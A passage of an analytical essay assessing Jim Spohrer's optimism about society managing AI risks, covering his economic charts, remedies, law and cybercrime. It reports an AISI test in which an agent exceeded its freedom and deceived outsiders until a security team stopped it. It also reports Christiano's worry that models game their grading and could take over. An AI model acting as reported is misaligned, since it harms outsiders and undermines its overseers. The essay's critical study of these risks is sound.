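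There was also no obvious bad actor in Spohrer's sense, since no person was trying to gain at the maintainer's expense. AISI wanted to measure what the models could do. If there had been any damage, it would have come from a legitimate organisation giving a capable agent a hard task and too much freedom. AISI (2026) considers this relevant beyond testing, because people increasingly leave AI to do long tasks unsupervised.

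The human in the loop, who stopped the code, was an outsider who had not agreed to supervise AISI's agent and got nothing from its work. If millions of people send out digital workers, the people who receive the workers' messages may have to do much of the checking. Under Spohrer's standard of win-win interaction, that work would count as a burden on the recipients, but it probably wouldn't appear in the sender's productivity figures.

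Spohrer's idea of a responsible actor helps more in deciding who should answer. The agent had no legal standing, but AISI and Anthropic are organisations that others can hold to account. AISI acknowledged that its own choices had partly enabled the behaviour. It worked with GitHub, which hosted the project, to remove what the agent had left behind and notify the people the agent had contacted. It also promised tighter network controls and live monitoring. These steps are accountability in practice, though they don't settle legal liability. If the code had done damage, it would seem fair for the victims to turn first to AISI, which set the task and opened the connection, and for AISI and Anthropic to argue afterwards about how much of the fault lay in the model.

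A private person with 100 digital workers would find it much harder to respond as AISI did. AISI had a security team that noticed unusual traffic and stopped the runs within an hour. Even so, the agents had started misbehaving on 25 July, three days before anyone noticed.

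## Why does he expect society to manage AI's risks, and is he right?

When a student on an online course asked Spohrer in late 2023 about controlling the progress of AI, he answered that it was not controllable, but that people are resilient and "can spring back from disasters". The exchange appears in service-science.info's *Reflecting on generative AI*, where he also recommends *The Knowledge*, Lewis Dartnell's book about rebuilding civilisation after a collapse. He is therefore optimistic while accepting that a good deal may go wrong, because he expects people to learn from the damage and invest in something better.

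### From amplifier to optimism

Spohrer starts from the idea that technology amplifies whoever uses it, and he recommends Kentaro Toyama's book *Geek Heresy* on this point. AI helps both a nurse and a fraudster get more done. Every technology also causes accidents. Spohrer's example is the button, which a small child can mistake for a sweet and choke on.

Investment then determines which uses grow, and by investment Spohrer means time and attention as well as money. He cites the message of Rutger Bregman's *Humankind* that people "get the future we invest in", for better or worse. For Spohrer, that means investing in business models and harm-reducing institutions as well as technology. In the case of video appointments, software lets a doctor see patients in distant villages, a subscription makes the service worth running, and licensing and privacy rules protect the patients. Spohrer expects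 trusted providers to replace the others, so actors who learn to invest wisely in all three areas should do better.

Amplification by itself gives no reason for optimism, because it helps good and bad actors alike. The argument works only if institutions reduce harm at least as fast as technology increases it. Suppose AI doubles the number of frauds a gang attempts each year, while better training and policing cut the average loss per attempt by 30 per cent. Total annual losses still rise by 40 per cent (2 × 0.7 = 1.4). They fall only if the average loss per attempt drops by more than half.

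Spohrer doesn't estimate either rate. His 2023 slides mention harms by bad actors scaling faster, which would be a serious problem for his argument if it continued. The slogan about investment also doesn't specify who "we" are. People can be harmed by a future that others invested in, as when a pensioner loses her savings to a scammer using a cloned voice.

### "Why I am optimistic"

Spohrer gives his reasons most fully in a passage at the end of a 2023 reading list, which he posted among ISSIP notices on his blog. He concedes that "very bad things may happen", but he thinks the friction over AI is producing an "overview effect", the change of outlook that astronauts describe after seeing the whole Earth from space. He thinks the pandemic contributed by showing people how connected they are. In his view, as responsible actors see the situation more clearly, they learn to invest in interactions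 with more benefits and fewer harms.

As evidence, he points out that social scientists, behavioural scientists and policymakers have joined engineers and business graduates in working on safety. He also expects AI to help people communicate across professions and systems of belief. In his other 2023 paper, he says he is most impressed by language models' ability to write from a particular point of view. Before buying a scheduling tool, a clinic could ask a model what objections a night nurse, a patient without a smartphone and an insurer would be likely to raise. This would cost little and probably be useful, although the clinic would still need to ask actual patients.

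The overview effect is the least convincing part of his argument. The pandemic showed people that they depended on strangers, but it also set off bitter disputes over vaccines and closed borders. The arrival of new professions is better evidence, though it shows effort, not results. Spohrer also lists seven books that make him optimistic, including Robert Wright's *NonZero* and Matt Ridley's *The Rational Optimist*, whose optimism rests on the long history of cooperation and exchange. But a trend over centuries can include terrible decades, and AI's risks may arrive within a decade.

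These reasons matter less than one of the things Spohrer lists as still missing in the same post: a widely adopted framework for responsible actors learning to invest in win-win outcomes, which he says "has not been developed". So in 2023 he was optimistic about a learning process that, by his own account, still lacked its main tool. His service innovation roadmaps are an attempt at such a framework.

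He also describes the alignment problem as the question of why people can use tools for good or bad purposes and who is to judge. AI researchers usually use the term for the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. In Spohrer's version, the danger comes from the user, and most of his remedies follow from that.

### Does the economic evidence help?

Spohrer's economic evidence is a chart in slides from 2025 that shows the falling cost of computing alongside American output per worker. Output per worker rises nearly 17-fold, from $10,000 in 1960 to $169,000 in 2023.

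Most of this rise is inflation. American GDP in 1960 was about $540 billion at the prices of the time, or roughly $10,000 for each of the 54 million people on nonfarm payrolls, so the chart's first figure is in 1960 dollars. By 2023, prices across the economy had risen nearly eightfold according to the GDP price index, and consumer prices had risen about tenfold.

| | 1960 | 2023 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
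| Spohrer's figures, unadjusted | $10,000 | $169,000 | 16.9 times |
| In 2023 dollars, by the GDP price index | about $79,000 | $169,000 | 2.1 times |
| In 2023 dollars, by consumer prices | about $103,000 | $169,000 | 1.6 times |

The GDP index is the better measure of output, and it implies growth of about 1.2 per cent a year. The multiple depends on who counts as a worker, but no reasonable definition brings it anywhere near 17.

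Even the adjusted chart doesn't show that computing caused the growth. Computing became cheaper throughout the period, but American productivity grew quickly in the 1960s, slowly from the early 1970s to the mid-1990s, quickly for about a decade and then slowly again. In 1987 the economist Robert Solow joked that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. Schooling, machinery and trade also changed over these decades. Spohrer explained the growth to the students by saying that a worker with a bulldozer digs more than one with a shovel. But he also told them that the biggest rises in GDP had come from social changes, such as women entering the workforce, and not from technology.

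An earlier version of the chart, on service-science.info, runs to 2080 and includes the projected price of a "broad digital worker", one able to do anything that any specialised digital worker can. Spohrer put the price at a million dollars by 2045, a thousand by 2065 and about one dollar by 2085. A thousandfold fall in 20 years is a halving every two years, so he seems simply to have extended Moore's law, the long-running trend towards cheaper computing. He had wanted to use revenue per employee for the chart's other line, but could only find GDP figures.

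Output per worker can also rise when people lose their jobs. If a firm with 100 workers produces $10 million a year, each worker accounts for $100,000. If it dismisses half of them and output drops to $8 million, output per worker rises to $160,000. Asked whether AI would increase output or reduce employment, Spohrer said "Both for sure – in waves", and predicted that people leaving big companies would go to more entrepreneurial ventures. That may happen, but the chart can't show whether the 50 people in the example found other work. It also doesn't measure how well society handles risk, since GDP includes even the fee a hospital pays a security firm to clean up after an attack.

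### The risks he names

In the 2021 keynote, Spohrer names two challenges, deskilling and malicious use, and says the big risk is that people will invest too little in upskilling. To explain deskilling, he uses a comparison he credits to Steve Jobs and Alan Kay, between bicycles and cars for the mind. Cycling makes people stronger, while driving everywhere makes them worse at walking. He wants AI to be more like the bicycle, but tired workers facing a deadline will often prefer AI that does the work for them.

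His later worries have more to do with institutions. The Pew Research Center and Elon University asked experts for the best and worst changes they expected in digital life by 2035, and Spohrer's answers appear in *Survey questions and predictions* on service-science.info. He predicted that criminals behind online scams and security breaches would go unpunished, and that this would slow the adoption of digital twins. Fraud does have this wider effect, because people who expect it stop trusting honest services too, though it is a little strange that he names slower adoption as the harm and not the victims' losses.

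He also predicted that a "winner-take-all mindset" would dominate relations among the United States, Russia, China and India. If he is right, the countries whose agreement matters most for AI will be the least inclined to invest in one another's safety. His remedies probably address this risk less than any other on his list.

### Would his remedies work?

Spohrer's most practical advice is about AI upskilling. When a student asked whether a bank should let its staff use ChatGPT, he said he would assume some already did without permission. He would quickly require a course for everyone, open a channel for questions, and appoint a few expert employees to lead. He would forbid staff to upload confidential data and require them to follow his own rule of checking what AI produces and disclosing its use. Anyone who broke the rules could lose their job. The plan is good partly because the bank can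 enforce it.

In humanity-centred design, an idea Spohrer takes from the designer Don Norman, designers consider other people, living things and long-term damage as well as users' needs, and they work with a community instead of designing for it. A delivery app that pleases customers by sending vans down a quiet street would meet the standard of human-centred design, which focuses on users, but might not meet this broader one. The approach helps designers notice such harms, but it doesn't give the residents any power to stop the vans.

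Spohrer also wants society to invest in its weakest links and not only reward its strongest. The idea suits computer security particularly well, because an attacker who wants a hospital's records needs only one receptionist to open the wrong attachment. An hour of training for that receptionist may improve security more than hiring another star engineer. Spohrer applies a similar idea to immigration, where he thinks slow routes to citizenship waste human potential.

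Policymakers could test such measures in a "world simulator" containing digital twins of all responsible actors. He hopes this would help predict harms to people whom services now neglect. Those people tend to leave fewer digital records, so the simulator might be least accurate about them. Ransomware gangs are also unlikely to provide accurate data for their own twins.

His most unusual proposal is Buy2Invest, under which people would invest in a retirement account whenever they bought something. Each account would hold an index fund, and central banks could set up an account for everyone. Spohrer presents it as a way to reduce poverty and doesn't tie it to AI in particular. It could still matter if AI shifts income from wages to profits, since ordinary people would own shares in the companies that gained.

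Who benefits would depend on the details. If the scheme put 1 per cent of each purchase into the account, and the fund grew by 5 per cent a year after inflation, someone who spent $30,000 a year would have about $36,000 after 40 years, while someone who spent $150,000 would have about $181,000. A person who lost her job to AI would buy less, and so save less when she needed help. An equal payment to everyone would do more for the poor. Shops might also raise their prices if they had to fund the contributions.

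### What about the law?

Spohrer's argument relies on institutions to reduce harms, but he has written little about which laws AI needs. When a student asked about the EU AI Act, he referred them to Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who he said was following the issues "better than me". He agreed that a few companies might gain too much power, and suggested searching for "regulatory capture", which happens when an industry comes to control its regulator. He was interested in the idea of requiring AI companies to watermark their output, but thought existing watermarks were easy to defeat.

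He does not seem to have proposed compulsory audits, licences or liability rules for AI. Deferring to a specialist is honest, but it leaves the part of his argument that is supposed to reduce harm much less developed than the part about skills. The rules he suggested for a bank work because a manager can dismiss an employee, but he names no equivalent for the bank itself or the company that supplies its AI.

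### Evidence on whether society is coping

Expert opinion gives him limited support. In a 2020 canvassing by Pew and Elon University, 68 per cent of the experts doubted that most AI systems would put the public good first by 2030. The canvassing was not scientific, so the percentage describes only those who answered. Spohrer could accept their view and remain optimistic, because good institutions can limit the harm from products that companies build mainly for profit. Inspections, for example, make food safer even though food companies don't put public health first.

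Cybercrime is a better test because Spohrer predicted trouble there. In November 2026 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks by people using AI agents, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The attackers used methods defenders already knew, but faster, more cheaply and more persistently. The agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly all the attacks it had seen.

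This fits Spohrer's account well. AI amplified what existing criminals could do, and the best defence was for ordinary organisations to learn what others already knew. But that defence was available before the attacks increased, and many organisations evidently hadn't adopted it, so knowing how to invest wisely is not enough to make people do it.

Stopping "nearly all" attacks may not be enough either when attacks become easy to launch. If a company faces 1,000 attempts a month and stops 99 per cent, 10 succeed. If AI raises the number of attempts to 10,000, the same defences let through 100, and the company has to stop 99.9 per cent to keep successful attacks at 10.

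Some of the attackers had paired automated tools with cheap open models. This is awkward for Spohrer, who led open-source AI work at IBM and describes himself as "pro open source". Closing the open models wouldn't have solved the problem, because open tools also help defenders and other attackers were using illicitly resold access to models. But his case for openness has to account for the crimes it makes cheaper to commit as well as its benefits.

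Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan take a position close to Spohrer's in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the speed of its effects will depend on how quickly people and organisations change. They urge institutional reform and call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. Their view supports Spohrer's choice of remedies more than his confidence in them, because a neglected defence is one that people haven't invested in. Organisations that are slow to change will also be slow to adopt safeguards.

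### A danger without a bad actor

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, is much more worried. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover" within three years, as Forbes Australia reported in *'Sock puppets'* (2026). He worries that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that the models are learning to game the grading. This is one expert's unquantified judgement, but it is a serious challenge to Spohrer because the harm would not require anyone to intend it. An amplifier makes its user's intentions more effective, whereas Christiano fears systems that pursue something their users never intended. In the UK test incident, an agent deceived outsiders without being told to, which is a small example of such behaviour, though very far from a takeover.

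Spohrer's forecasts may also make this danger seem more distant than it is. He told the students that artificial general intelligence would arrive no earlier than 2035 to 2040, and perhaps not until 2060 to 2080. These dates are late partly because he requires such an AI to take responsibility for its actions, which he thinks needs a legal foundation as well as better technology. But an AI wouldn't need legal standing to be dangerous. A very capable one that answered to nobody would be what Christiano fears, even though it would fail Spohrer's test.

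Spohrer does not appear to have answered this argument directly, although in 2023 he noted that OpenAI's testers were looking for "power seeking" in GPT-4. His framework suggests a reply. The companies that train these models are responsible actors, and if a model games its grading, that reflects their decision to invest more in capability than in checking. Governments could require outside tests before a company trained or released a stronger model. Owners could also refuse to let an AI negotiate or decide for them until it had earned their trust.

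This inferred reply is partly reasonable, since people choose to train models. But it depends on safeguards working before a disaster happens. People can recover from a disaster only if they are still in charge afterwards, and victims can't sue a company if everyone, including the company, has lost control.

Competition makes it harder to put safeguards in place in advance. A company that stops to check its model may lose customers to one that doesn't, and a government may likewise fear falling behind a rival country. Spohrer has warned students about lose-lose cycles of this kind. An agreement binding all the competitors could break the cycle, but he hasn't explained how countries with a winner-take-all mindset would reach one, and on Christiano's estimate they may have only three years.
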